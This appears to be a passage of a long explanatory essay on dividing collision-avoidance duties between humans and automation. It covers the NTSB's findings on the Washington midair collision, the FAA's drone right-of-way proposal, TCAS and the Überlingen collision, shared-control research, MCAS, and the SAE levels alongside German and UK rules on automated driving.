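The NTSB issued 50 new recommendations, several of them about what people can perceive. It asked the FAA to train controllers in the limits of see-and-avoid, to make tower alerts reflect the severity of a conflict, and to introduce technology that detects blocked radio messages. It also wanted airline pilots' charts to show helicopter routes. Investigators interviewed four PSA pilots, and two didn't know the routes existed.

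Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) lets aircraft share their positions by radio. ADS-B Out continually broadcasts an aircraft's position, and ADS-B In receives the positions of others. Since 2020, the FAA has required most aircraft to have ADS-B Out in busy airspace and above 10,000 feet. The NTSB also recommends that these aircraft have ADS-B In, with alerts that the crew can hear.

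A simulation suggests that a system using ADS-B would have told the jet's crew "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" 59 seconds before the collision, and warned them again at 35 seconds. The actual alert came at 19 seconds and didn't tell them where to look.

But an alert has to reach someone who can use it. The helicopter crew had tablets that could have displayed a warning 48 seconds before the collision. Other pilots from their brigade said they didn't usually watch their tablets on these routes because the flying was too demanding, and that they couldn't hear the alerts over the noise.

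Aviation Week's *FAA Suspends Helicopter ATC Visual Separations* describes two incidents in early 2026, in San Antonio and Burbank, in which a helicopter crossed the path of an airplane cleared to land. Both helicopters turned away in time. In March, the FAA ended visual separation for helicopters that cross the paths of arriving or departing aircraft in busy airspace (FAA's *Interim Helicopter Separation Procedures* (2026)). Controllers now use radar to keep the aircraft a set distance apart.

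Restricting visual separation restores an independent check on where the aircraft are, but it also causes delays. According to the NTSB's analysis, always using standard distances at Reagan National would probably require controllers to hold helicopters back frequently, and could also require them to tell airplanes to abandon landings frequently. AIN's *FAA Mandates Radar for Separation between Airplanes and Helicopters* (2026) reports that urgent medical and police helicopter flights, which get priority, may disrupt airlines. The FAA nevertheless judged the restriction effective and decided to make it permanent from 24 December 2026, according to AVweb's *FAA Makes Helicopter Separation Ban Permanent*. Visual separation remains available in other situations.

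### Drones that rely on broadcasts

A drone can also have trouble detecting a helicopter, and it has no pilot on board to look for one. An operator who keeps the drone in view can watch the surrounding sky herself. But companies want to fly drones far beyond the operator's sight, mostly at low altitude, and until now they have needed case-by-case exemptions. In August 2025, the FAA proposed new regulations, Part 108, to make these flights routine.

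The proposal would change who gives way. As FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) explains, a Part 108 drone would have the right of way over a crewed aircraft unless at least one of these conditions held:

- The crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative device.
- The two are in Class B or Class C airspace, around busy airports.
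- The crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.
- They are over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated kind.

When a crop-spraying plane meets a delivery drone over open farmland, the drone must yield if the plane is broadcasting its position. Otherwise, the plane's pilot must yield.

One argument for the proposal is that a drone can locate a broadcasting aircraft with a radio receiver, but needs cameras, radar or other sensors to detect a silent one. Some commenters called those sensors prohibitively expensive and said nobody had adequately proved that they improve safety. A single transmitter on a crewed aircraft can alert every suitably equipped drone nearby, so the pilot may be the cheapest cost avoider under Calabresi's economic argument. The rule would also give pilots a reason to install a transmitter without forcing them to.

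Supporters expect considerable benefits from routine drone flights. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) points to emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics, but adds that success depends on getting the safety design right.

### Can a pilot yield to a drone?

Making silent aircraft yield is a problem because their pilots can hardly see a small drone. In test flights the NTSB cited, most pilots without a warning noticed a conflicting aircraft only once it was within 1 to 2 nautical miles. As a rough estimate, a pilot who notices a 10-metre-wide aircraft at 1 nautical mile would notice a 1-metre-wide drone at about 185 metres, assuming this distance shrinks in proportion to width. A helicopter flying at 100 knots covers 185 metres in less than 4 seconds.

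The proposal therefore matches duty to what a party can detect only in the drone's case. It relieves the drone of a duty to avoid aircraft it can't detect, but it doesn't ensure that the pilot can detect the drone.

The drone operator's receiver picks up nothing whether the sky is empty or a nearby aircraft isn't transmitting, so she can't tell the difference. The drone would keep flying and could hit the aircraft even though she had obeyed the rule.

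The FAA received about 3,100 comments, and more than half discussed the right of way. Critics raised practical concerns about making crewed aircraft yield and said that rules that vary from place to place would confuse people. For example, a pilot without a transmitter might have the right of way over a city and lose it a few minutes later over farmland.

The proposed exceptions partly address this problem. They protect pilots around airports and over crowded areas, where traffic is heavier or a crash could hurt more people on the ground. In Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas, drones would also need "detect-and-avoid" equipment that can find aircraft that aren't broadcasting. The Army helicopter in the Washington collision was in Class B airspace and wasn't sending an ADS-B signal, so a Part 108 drone in its path would have had to detect it another way. A helicopter flying over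 open country without broadcasting would not have this protection.

Extending the detect-and-avoid requirement to all Part 108 flights would address the objection more directly, if the equipment works. It would place the duty on the drone's operator, who brings the new hazard into the airspace. Some commenters preferred this approach and suggested that drone operators should bear more of the cost of sharing the airspace. The FAA responded that these commenters had not solved the practical problems that others had identified. But high cost is a reason to limit drone flights as well as to relax the requirement. If detecting aircraft that don't broadcast their position is too expensive in some area, the FAA could keep drones out of it or require every aircraft there to broadcast.

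Many commenters supported wider use of position broadcasting, and some thought requiring it was the only workable way to reduce the risk of collisions. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out, which broadcasts an aircraft's position, below 500 feet but didn't propose it because of the cost and burden. Portable transmitters might be cheaper. If a pilot broadcast her position, she wouldn't need to see the drone, because the drone would receive her position and have to yield.

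But a transmitter can fail without the pilot noticing. The Black Hawk's crew probably thought they had turned on its ADS-B transmitter, but it had the wrong settings. Investigators found no record of an ADS-B signal from the helicopter after the Army installed the transponder in April 2023. The missing signal did not contribute to the collision, because radar was still tracking the helicopter and the jet had no ADS-B receiver. But if a pilot whose transmitter had such a fault met a Part 108 drone over farmland, she would expect the drone to yield, and it would carry on as if she weren't there.

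In January 2026, the FAA reopened the public comment period for 14 days, mainly to ask about alternative transmitters. It asked which devices were available, whether they could preserve a pilot's anonymity, and whether they could alert the user when they weren't working. Such an alert would help the pilot recognize that she had to yield, but she would still need a way to find the drone.

On 3 December 2026, AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs was still reviewing the final rule, which it had received in July. Congress had set a deadline of 7 December. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

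## How far should a machine go when it detects the hazard first?

A drone that picks up a nearby aircraft's broadcast can change course by itself. Many other machines only sound an alarm when they detect a hazard before their overseer does. Between these extremes, a machine can recommend an action, push on the controls without taking over, or refuse a command that would make things worse. A more forceful response depends less on the human but does more harm when the machine is wrong.

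### Warning

Forward collision warning, which many cars now have, is a simple example. A radar or camera measures the distance to the vehicle in front and how fast the gap is closing. If the gap is 30 metres and closing at 10 metres per second, a collision is 3 seconds away. When that time falls below a threshold and the driver isn't braking, the car beeps.

Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (2017) that cars with a warning alone hit the vehicle in front 27 percent less often than cars without one. When the car could also brake by itself, the reduction was 50 percent.

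Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use probabilities to show why braking should do better. A warning prevents an accident only if three things happen:

P(a warning prevents the accident) = P(the machine detects the danger) × P(it detects that the driver isn't acting) × P(the driver acts in time after the warning)

If the machine brakes by itself, the last factor no longer applies. Suppose the three probabilities are 95, 99 and 60 percent. Warnings would then prevent 56 percent of accidents, and automatic braking would prevent 94 percent.

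False alarms are equally likely whether the machine warns the driver or acts by itself, because they depend on the same sensors. An unnecessary beep is annoying and may teach the driver to distrust the system, while unnecessary emergency braking may cause the car behind to hit hers. Engineers can reduce false alarms by letting the machine gather information for longer before it responds. This suits a machine that acts by itself better than one that warns, since a late warning leaves the driver too little time to react.

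### Advising

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns of danger and recommends what to do. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses their replies to estimate when they will be closest. According to the *ACAS Safety Letter*, a "traffic advisory" comes 20 to 48 seconds before that moment, so that the crew can look for the other aircraft and get ready. If the danger continues, a "resolution advisory" follows, such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one advises climbing and the other descending.

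This coordination works only if both crews follow the advice. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The single controller handling both aircraft from Zurich noticed the conflict too late to keep them the required distance apart.

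| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | | The controller tells the crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises "descend", and the crew starts to do so | TCAS advises "climb", but the crew follows the controller |
| 22 | TCAS advises a faster descent | The crew continues to descend |
| 13 | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" to the controller | |
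| 8 | | TCAS advises a faster climb |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew heard the advice. One of them pointed out that it was to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The collision would probably have been avoided if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. If the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS advised, the aircraft would have moved apart. If the Boeing's crew had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below them. The danger arose because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller, who couldn't see either resolution advisory on his screen.

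The crews also lacked a clear rule about whether to obey TCAS or the controller. The German accident investigation agency, BFU, found in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. It also criticized the Swiss air traffic company, which had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested.

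IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM*, a guide based on international provisions, says that pilots must follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must notify the controller immediately. Pilots have better reason to follow TCAS because it coordinates the two aircraft directly and can revise its advice within seconds. The controller may know more about the wider traffic, but can deal with it once the immediate danger has passed.

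A clear rule still doesn't guarantee that pilots follow the advice correctly. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* cites a 2021 study by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, in which crews responded correctly to 58.7 percent of resolution advisories. In another 29.8 percent, they changed course but didn't reach the required target. In the rest, they did nothing, overreacted or sometimes did the opposite of what was advised. For "climb" and "descend" advisories, only 33.7 percent of responses were correct.

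Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, describe an assessment covering nine million flight hours that classed only 38 percent of advisories as followed. They found markedly better compliance 12 seconds after the advisory, which suggests that some crews respond late rather than refuse. Partial compliance may still prevent a collision, but these figures make it unsafe to assume that crews will act correctly on good advice.

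The wording of an alert can also cause errors. Learmount reports in *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* that an airliner narrowly avoided a collision after its pilot responded to "adjust vertical speed" by climbing much faster. A later version of TCAS replaced this phrase with "level off".

Airbus sells a feature that acts on the advice automatically. If the crew leaves the autopilot on, the aircraft flies the recommended manoeuvre, but the pilots can take over at any time. In Airbus's analysis of more than 130,000 flights, crews left the autopilot on for 91 percent of resolution advisories. Airbus has a commercial interest in the result, and crews' acceptance doesn't prove that the feature prevents collisions. But a modelling study by SESAR, a European air traffic research programme, found that automatic responses within 4 seconds made TCAS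 significantly safer, whatever share of other pilots complied.

### Guiding through the controls

A machine can also act with the human instead of telling her what to do. In one form of haptic shared control, a motor nudges a car's steering wheel, and the driver can relax and follow or grip harder and overrule it. Either way, she feels which way it is pushing.

*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) tested how well this works when the driver and the machine can perceive different hazards. Eleven people drove a simulated vehicle at 10 metres per second along a winding road with ten obstacles. On each run, the researchers hid two obstacles from the driver and two others from the machine. An obstacle came into view about 4 seconds before the vehicle would hit it.

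The participants tried three arrangements. With haptic shared control, the driver and the machine could both steer throughout. With "Autopilot", the machine steered until the driver pressed a button to take over. With "Active Safety", the driver steered until the machine detected an impending collision and forced the wheel to turn.

| Who could detect the obstacle | Hits with haptic shared control | Hits with Autopilot | Hits with Active Safety |
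|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 of 198 | 5 of 198 | 3 of 198 |
| Only the machine | 3 of 66 | 4 of 66 | 19 of 66 |
| Only the driver | 2 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 0 of 66 |

Drivers without the machine's help hit every obstacle they couldn't see, so all three arrangements helped considerably. But Active Safety failed in 29 percent of cases where only the machine could detect the obstacle. Drivers often refused to let go of the wheel when it turned for no reason they could see. Giving the duty to the party that perceives the hazard therefore isn't enough if the other party still holds the controls and doesn't know why they are moving.

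Cooperation also caused some mistakes. Working alone, neither the drivers nor the machine hit any obstacles they could perceive, but together they hit 9 of the 594 that both could perceive. Haptic shared control had the fewest hits overall, but its advantage over Autopilot could easily be due to chance. The participants knew how many obstacles the researchers would hide and met one every few seconds, so a driver who rarely needs help might respond differently.

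### When averaging fails

The human and machine don't have to hold the same wheel. In policy blending, software combines a command from the human's joystick with a command from the machine. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, gives the usual formula:

u = K_h × u_h + K_R × u_R, where K_h + K_R = 1

Here u_h is the human's command, u_R is the robot's, and the weights K_h and K_R determine how much each counts. If the operator commands a speed of 2 metres per second, the robot's own command is 1, and the weights are equal, the robot moves at 1.5.

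Averaging the operator's and the machine's commands is usually a sensible compromise for speed, but it may not be for direction. Suppose a robot has to pass a pillar and must keep its centre at least 1 metre from the pillar's centre. The operator steers to pass 1.5 metres to the left, and the robot plans to pass 1.5 metres to the right. Both paths are safe, but averaging them with equal weights sends the robot straight into the pillar.

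Unequal weights often don't help. Measured to the left of the pillar, the blended path is:

K_h × 1.5 + (1 − K_h) × (−1.5) = 3K_h − 1.5 metres

This must be at least 1 to clear the pillar on the left, so the operator needs a weight of at least 5/6. The robot needs a weight of at least 5/6 to clear it on the right. Any operator weight between 1/6 and 5/6 combines two safe commands into one that hits the pillar.

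The safe positions don't form a convex set, so a point between two safe positions may be unsafe, and blending two safe motions can cause a collision. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) found such collisions in simulation even when the simulated human steered almost perfectly. Blending is still among the most widely used methods, according to *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026).

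Finding one weight that works well in every situation is also hard. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) simulated a robot that repeated a learned path after someone had moved the obstacle. The highest weight the robot could have without causing a collision was 0.1 in one scenario and 0.6 in another. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) used 0.5 as a rule of thumb.

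Blending can still be useful if the human can easily increase her share. In *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), a walking robot reduced its weight in the blend from 0.3 to 0.1 whenever the operator moved the joystick. Operators used the joystick 42 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent when they controlled the robot alone. In the three trials for which the researchers show distances, the robot's closest approach to the centre of an obstacle was 25 centimetres with assistance and 16 centimetres without it.

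Trautman's solution to the pillar problem is to keep both ways around it as options until the robot has taken the operator's command into account. Each path gets a score:

score = probability that the robot's own planning gives the path × e^(−d² ÷ 2γ)

where d is the distance between that path and the operator's, and γ sets how far the robot may depart from her wishes. Suppose the robot gives the right-hand path a probability of 60 percent and the left-hand path 40 percent, and γ is 1. The operator wants to go left, so d is 0 for the left-hand path and 3 for the right-hand one. Their scores are 0.4 and about 0.007, and the robot goes left. The operator settles which side to take, and the robot can still correct her path on that side if it would pass too close.

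Trautman also proved that ordinary blending is a special case of this method, in which the robot considers only one path and treats its uncertainty about that path as a bell curve. The human's weight is then σ ÷ (σ + γ), where σ is the variance of the bell curve. A less certain robot therefore gives the human more control, but it has already discarded the other safe path.

### Sharing or trading control of a car

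Haptic shared control has a similar problem if the driver steers left and the motor pushes right, although the driver can at least feel the disagreement. De Winter and colleagues debate, among other questions, whether the benefits justify such conflicts. David Abbink argues for haptic shared control, Joost de Winter argues for traded control, and Bastiaan Petermeijer tries to reconcile the two positions.

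Abbink thinks that fading attention, loss of skill and excessive trust result from handing control back and forth. A driver who keeps steering can feel the machine's limits and correct a mistake without switching the system off. In a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, the sensors failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers with haptic shared control stayed in their lane, while all the drivers supervising full automation drove off the road.

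De Winter replies that such an unlucky failure is rare, and that a driver who stays involved can still make mistakes. Haptic guidance improves ordinary steering only slightly. In one simulator study, it reduced drivers' average distance from the middle of a narrow lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, but they also drove faster, at 113 kilometres per hour instead of 106.

His strongest evidence comes from a simulated emergency in which the car had to steer around a pedestrian. Assuming that the automation steers correctly 99 percent of the time and into oncoming traffic 1 percent of the time, de Winter estimates the number of collisions in 1,000 such emergencies:

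- 10 if the automation has full control
- 55 with strong haptic guidance
- 228 with weak haptic guidance

Full automation would cause fewer collisions even if it steered the wrong way in a quarter of emergencies, but this calculation includes only real emergencies. A car that swerves for a pedestrian who isn't there could cause a collision, and even a small rate of such errors would matter because people spend far more time driving normally than in emergencies.

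Abbink excludes emergency braking and steering from his argument because they step in only when a human would be too slow. Drivers don't accelerate toward an obstacle trusting the car to stop at the last moment, so these systems are less likely to make them complacent. De Winter objects that this exclusion removes the best examples of traded control from the debate.

Petermeijer points out that there is little evidence that drivers with their hands on the wheel also pay attention to the road. The Volvo experiments support his doubt, since most drivers who crashed under the hands-on rule were holding the wheel. But on a test track where the car passed close to a parked vehicle, drivers preferred haptic shared control to having to take over completely.

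Petermeijer concludes that traded control suits simple, structured environments, where the car can request a takeover early or bring itself to safety. Shared control suits moderately complex ones, where the machine's limits are uncertain and the driver may have to correct it quickly. This fits what we know about takeover times, but his graph comparing the methods is a hypothesis. Few studies have tested both with the same underlying automation.

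### Refusing an input

Sometimes the driver is about to create the hazard, for example by changing lanes into the path of a faster car. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish two ways the car can intervene. With "hard protection", the car ignores her steering for a moment. With "soft protection", the wheel becomes stiffer, but she can still turn it with more force.

Hard protection prevents more accidents when the machine is right, because it doesn't depend on the driver changing her mind. But when the machine is wrong, it stops her from making a safe lane change, or perhaps from escaping another hazard that only she has seen.

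Airbus airliners have used hard protection for decades. In normal operation, their computers prevent a pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. When an Airbus A320 lost power in both engines and landed on the Hudson River in 2009, the NTSB found that this protection allowed the captain to pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. But the computer reduced his last nose-up command, so the aircraft didn't reach the angle it could have. The NTSB recommended teaching pilots that this can happen.

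Drivers don't always welcome such protection. Inagaki and Sheridan describe simulator experiments in which people readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but were less willing to let the car block a lane change. They suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do more easily than one that stops them from doing what they want. The computer in these experiments never made mistakes, so drivers may resist being blocked even by a perfect detector.

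### Taking over

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force introduced in 2014, takes full control from the pilot for a few seconds. It continually works out how the aircraft could pull up and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When a crash is about to become unavoidable, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot.

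Fighter pilots often fly low and dive toward the ground on purpose, so intervening early would interfere with their work. The designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was to avoid impeding the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions. The system therefore waits until a second or two before it would be too late to act. By then, a pilot aware of the ground would normally have pulled up. The pilot can also override the system.

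In a cockpit video from 2016, a student loses consciousness in a hard turn and his F-16 dives while his instructor shouts at him to recover. The system pulls the aircraft up as he is regaining consciousness. By 2019, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving seven aircraft and eight pilots. The student could not have responded to a warning while unconscious, and he had no better plan that the system might have overridden.

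Automatic emergency braking works on the same principle. The car usually warns the driver first, then brakes if a collision is imminent. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, reported in 2025 that automatic braking reduced crashes into the vehicle in front by 46 percent in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52 percent in models from 2021 to 2023. These figures come from real crashes, so they include the effect of any tendency of drivers to take less care because the car might brake for them.

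The benefits of automatic emergency braking depend on what the sensors can detect. Cicchino found in 2022 that systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced crashes with them by 27 percent overall, but made no measurable difference on unlit roads at night. False activations also occur, and US regulators have investigated complaints from Honda and Tesla drivers whose cars braked for no apparent reason.

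### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how badly an automatic takeover can go wrong. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic control system meant to push the nose down if the aircraft approached a stall. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

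On the Lion Air flight that crashed in 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up with a switch, and after a few seconds MCAS pushed it down again. The pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control. They could have stopped it by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail, but first they had to work out what was wrong while the same false reading set off other alarms.

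Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within seconds. An NTSB review in 2019 found that Boeing's simulator tests did not include all the alarms that a faulty sensor would cause. According to a 2020 report by the US House Transportation Committee, one Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.

In the 2019 Ethiopian Airlines crash, the pilots cut the power to the motor that MCAS used to adjust the tail, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The pilots had a way to override MCAS, but it was of little use at that speed.

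The redesigned system compares the readings from both sensors and doesn't activate if they disagree. It acts only once each time the aircraft approaches a stall, and weakly enough that the pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the controls.

### Who should have the final say?

A common principle of automation design is that the human must have final authority over the machine. Under the international Convention on Road Traffic of 1968, a driver likewise "shall in all circumstances have his vehicle under control". The principle makes sense because the human may know something the machine's sensors missed, and because it seems unfair to hold her responsible for an action she couldn't stop.

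Inagaki and Sheridan argue that safety sometimes requires the machine to take authority without human permission. A human may notice a hazard too late, misunderstand it, or understand it but have no time to act. Giving her all the authority in these cases doesn't help her prevent the accident or make it any fairer to blame her afterwards.

Their argument shows that action prevents more accidents than warnings, but a designer also has to count the harm from false activations. Suppose a machine has detected an apparent hazard and can either warn the human or act. If an unnecessary warning costs nothing, acting is better on average when:

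q × (1 − w − r) × C > (1 − q) × (1 − v) × F

- q is the probability that the hazard is real.
- r is the probability that the human would avoid it in time after a warning.
- w is the probability that she would wrongly cancel a correct action.
- v is the probability that she would cancel a mistaken action before it did harm.
- C is the cost of the accident, and F is the cost of a mistaken action that nobody cancels.

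Suppose an accident costs $20,000 and the human can't override the machine, so w and v are both 0. The table shows how likely the hazard must be before the machine should act.

| Chance that the human responds to a warning in time | A mistaken action costs $500 | A mistaken action costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 6 percent | 71 percent |
| 95 percent | 33 percent | 95 percent |

The time available to respond mainly affects r. A driver with half a second can do almost nothing with a warning, so the case for automatic braking is strong. If she has half a minute, she can probably look for herself and choose a better response than an emergency stop.

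Both the reliability of the sensor and the rarity of the hazard affect q. Airliners seldom come close to a stall, so a single alarming reading may well be a sensor fault. If a second, independent sensor gives a similar reading, a real stall becomes much more likely. The machine might therefore be justified in acting when two sensors indicate a stall, but only in warning the pilots when one does.

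The same action can do more harm in some situations than in others when it is activated falsely. Stopping a warehouse robot in an empty aisle delays it by a few seconds, while stopping a car on a motorway may cause a crash. A designer can reduce this harm by making the action brief or limiting its strength, as Boeing eventually did.

An easy override makes it safer to let the machine act first. If a mistaken action would cost $20,000 and the human responds to 60 percent of warnings in time, the machine should act only if the hazard is at least 71 percent likely. If she would cancel 90 percent of its mistaken actions and only 10 percent of its correct ones, that threshold falls to 25 percent. But she can be this selective only if she knows that the machine is acting, understands why, and has time to stop it. The 737 MAX pilots had a way to switch MCAS off, but too little time and information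 to use it reliably. The drivers in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment could easily resist the wheel but couldn't see the obstacle it was steering around.

The human's final say is therefore most valuable when she has information that the machine lacks and enough time to use it. In the example of the bent warehouse bracket, the robot can stop before it reaches the shelf and show the operator its measurements. It needn't wait for her permission to stop, because stopping does little harm. Once someone has inspected the shelf, she can decide whether to send the robot on.

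## Which hazards do driving rules leave to the human?

A driver whose car is driving itself may notice something the car has missed. Suppose a police officer near a crash on a motorway is waving traffic toward the next exit. The car detects a person at the roadside but doesn't recognize the signal, so it keeps going without asking for help. The woman in the driver's seat looks up from her phone and sees the officer. Whether she has to do anything depends on the type of system in her car and the country she is in.

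### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards, sorts driving automation into six levels. The current edition of its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) counts steering and controlling speed as part of the moment-to-moment work of driving, but not choosing the destination or route. That work also includes "object and event detection and response", which means noticing things such as pedestrians, working out what they are and responding to them.

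| Level | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding | Taking over at the system's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver does one, car does the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Car | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Car | Car | Human, when the car asks or has an evident fault |
| 4 | Car | Car | Car |
| 5 | Car | Car | Car |

Levels 4 and 5 differ in where the car can drive itself. A Level 4 car might do so only in one city centre, while a Level 5 car could do so anywhere a human could drive.

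At Level 2, the woman must respond to the officer, because detecting hazards and responding to them is her job for the whole trip. The car may recognize many hazards, but she can't assume it has recognized this one. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, explains that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving.

At Level 3, the human no longer has to monitor the road, but she has to be "receptive", which SAE compares to noticing a fire alarm without having watched for it. She must respond if the car asks her to take over or if it develops a fault she can plainly feel. For example, she should take over if a front tyre bursts and the car pulls to the left, but SAE doesn't expect her to notice if the glass falls out of a side mirror.

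The officer's signal is neither a request nor a fault, so SAE's definition gives her no role in responding to it. If the car had recognized that emergency workers were diverting traffic, it would have asked her to drive, as in one of SAE's examples. After such a request, a Level 3 car can keep driving for at least several seconds. If she still hasn't responded after a longer time, the car may make a controlled stop in its lane.

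At Level 4, she is a passenger even in the driver's seat. The car might prompt her to drive, but she can ignore the prompt because the car can bring itself to a safe stop. SAE also allows a Level 4 car to delay giving her control when she requests it, so she might see the officer but be unable to steer toward the exit immediately.

SAE bases its levels on what the manufacturer expects each party to do, so a driver who ignores the road at Level 1 still has the role of driver. Testing alone can't reveal a car's level. The duty to respond to police signals is the driver's at Level 2 and the car's at Level 3, regardless of how many signals the system can recognize.

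SAE's approach differs from perception-based allocation, which would divide responsibility according to what each party can detect. SAE's approach lets the driver know her role before she sets off. But it works only if the car can perceive the hazards it is responsible for, and SAE sets no minimum for what the car must perceive. The SAE levels only describe automation, so laws and safety regulations have to set the requirements.

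### When the human notices and the car doesn't

The main legal texts give different answers in the officer's case.

| Rules | Who has to respond to the officer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 (Level 2) | The driver | In force since 2024 |
| UN Regulation 157 (Level 3) | The car, which may ask the driver to take over | In force since 2021 |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1b (Level 3) | The car, and also the driver if it is obvious that the car is no longer operating as intended | In force since 2017 |
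| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The car, unless it has asked the human and her time to respond has run out | Passed in 2024, with full implementation planned for 2027 |
| UN rules on automated driving systems | The car, while the system is active | Adopted in June 2026 |

A car model must meet UN vehicle regulations before it can be sold in the countries that apply them. These regulations bind manufacturers and leave most of the driver's duties to national law. Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The driver remains responsible, and the car must check that she is paying attention and warn her if she isn't.

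Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without supervision. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from 2023. The car must check that the driver is in her seat and available. When the driver needs to take over, the car issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand". The regulation gives roadworks and approaching emergency vehicles as examples of events that require one.

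If she doesn't respond, the car starts a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, such as slowing to a stop. It must first wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the demand, except after a severe failure. A car at 130 km/h travels about 360 metres in that time, so it has to keep avoiding hazards while it waits. This wait doesn't help with the officer, because the car hasn't detected anything that would trigger a demand. The driver can override the system by steering or braking, but the regulation doesn't require her to.

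### Germany's "obvious circumstances"

German law does give her a duty. Someone who switches on an automated driving function is still legally the driver, according to Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the official online text of the Road Traffic Act. Under section 1b, she may turn her attention away from the traffic and the controls, but she must stay "wahrnehmungsbereit", or ready to perceive. She has to take over without delay in either of two cases:

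- The system asks her to.
- She recognizes, or obvious circumstances mean that she must recognize, that the conditions for using the function as intended no longer hold.

The second case goes further than SAE's definition of Level 3, which mentions only requests and evident faults. But a hazard matters under this clause only if it shows that the car is outside its intended use, so the clause doesn't give her a general duty to avoid every hazard she notices.

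Responding to a police officer's signal is probably left to the human driver. If the manufacturer's instructions exclude roads where police are directing traffic, the driver can tell from seeing the officer that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. If they don't exclude such roads, the car should be able to obey the officer, because section 1a requires the system to be capable of following the traffic rules that apply to drivers, including police signals. A car that ignores the signal isn't meeting that requirement.

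A driver who never looked up is a harder case. The law allows her to read a message, so she could easily miss one officer at the roadside. She would find it harder to explain missing a row of flashing blue lights, or every other car leaving at the exit. The word "obvious" means she cannot avoid the duty by ignoring everything, but a court has to decide afterwards how much she should have noticed.

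Germany's federation of consumer organizations (vzbv) objected to similar uncertainty in the draft law. Its *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) criticized the draft for not defining a "timely" takeover request or "intended use", and called for technical measures to ensure that people used the function as intended. The current law requires the car to warn the driver if she misuses the function. It also requires a takeover request to leave her enough time, but doesn't specify how many seconds.

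These rules will apply to few drivers soon. Sections 1a and 1b cover only Level 3, according to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Autonomes Fahren*, 2026). Mercedes-Benz and BMW had won approval for Level 3 systems, but announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering them because of high costs and low demand.

### The UK's "user-in-charge"

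The UK chose a clearer boundary. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a person in a position to control the car becomes a "user-in-charge" while an authorized self-driving feature is on, and she commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. If the car ignores the officer, she isn't criminally liable, even if she watched it happen.

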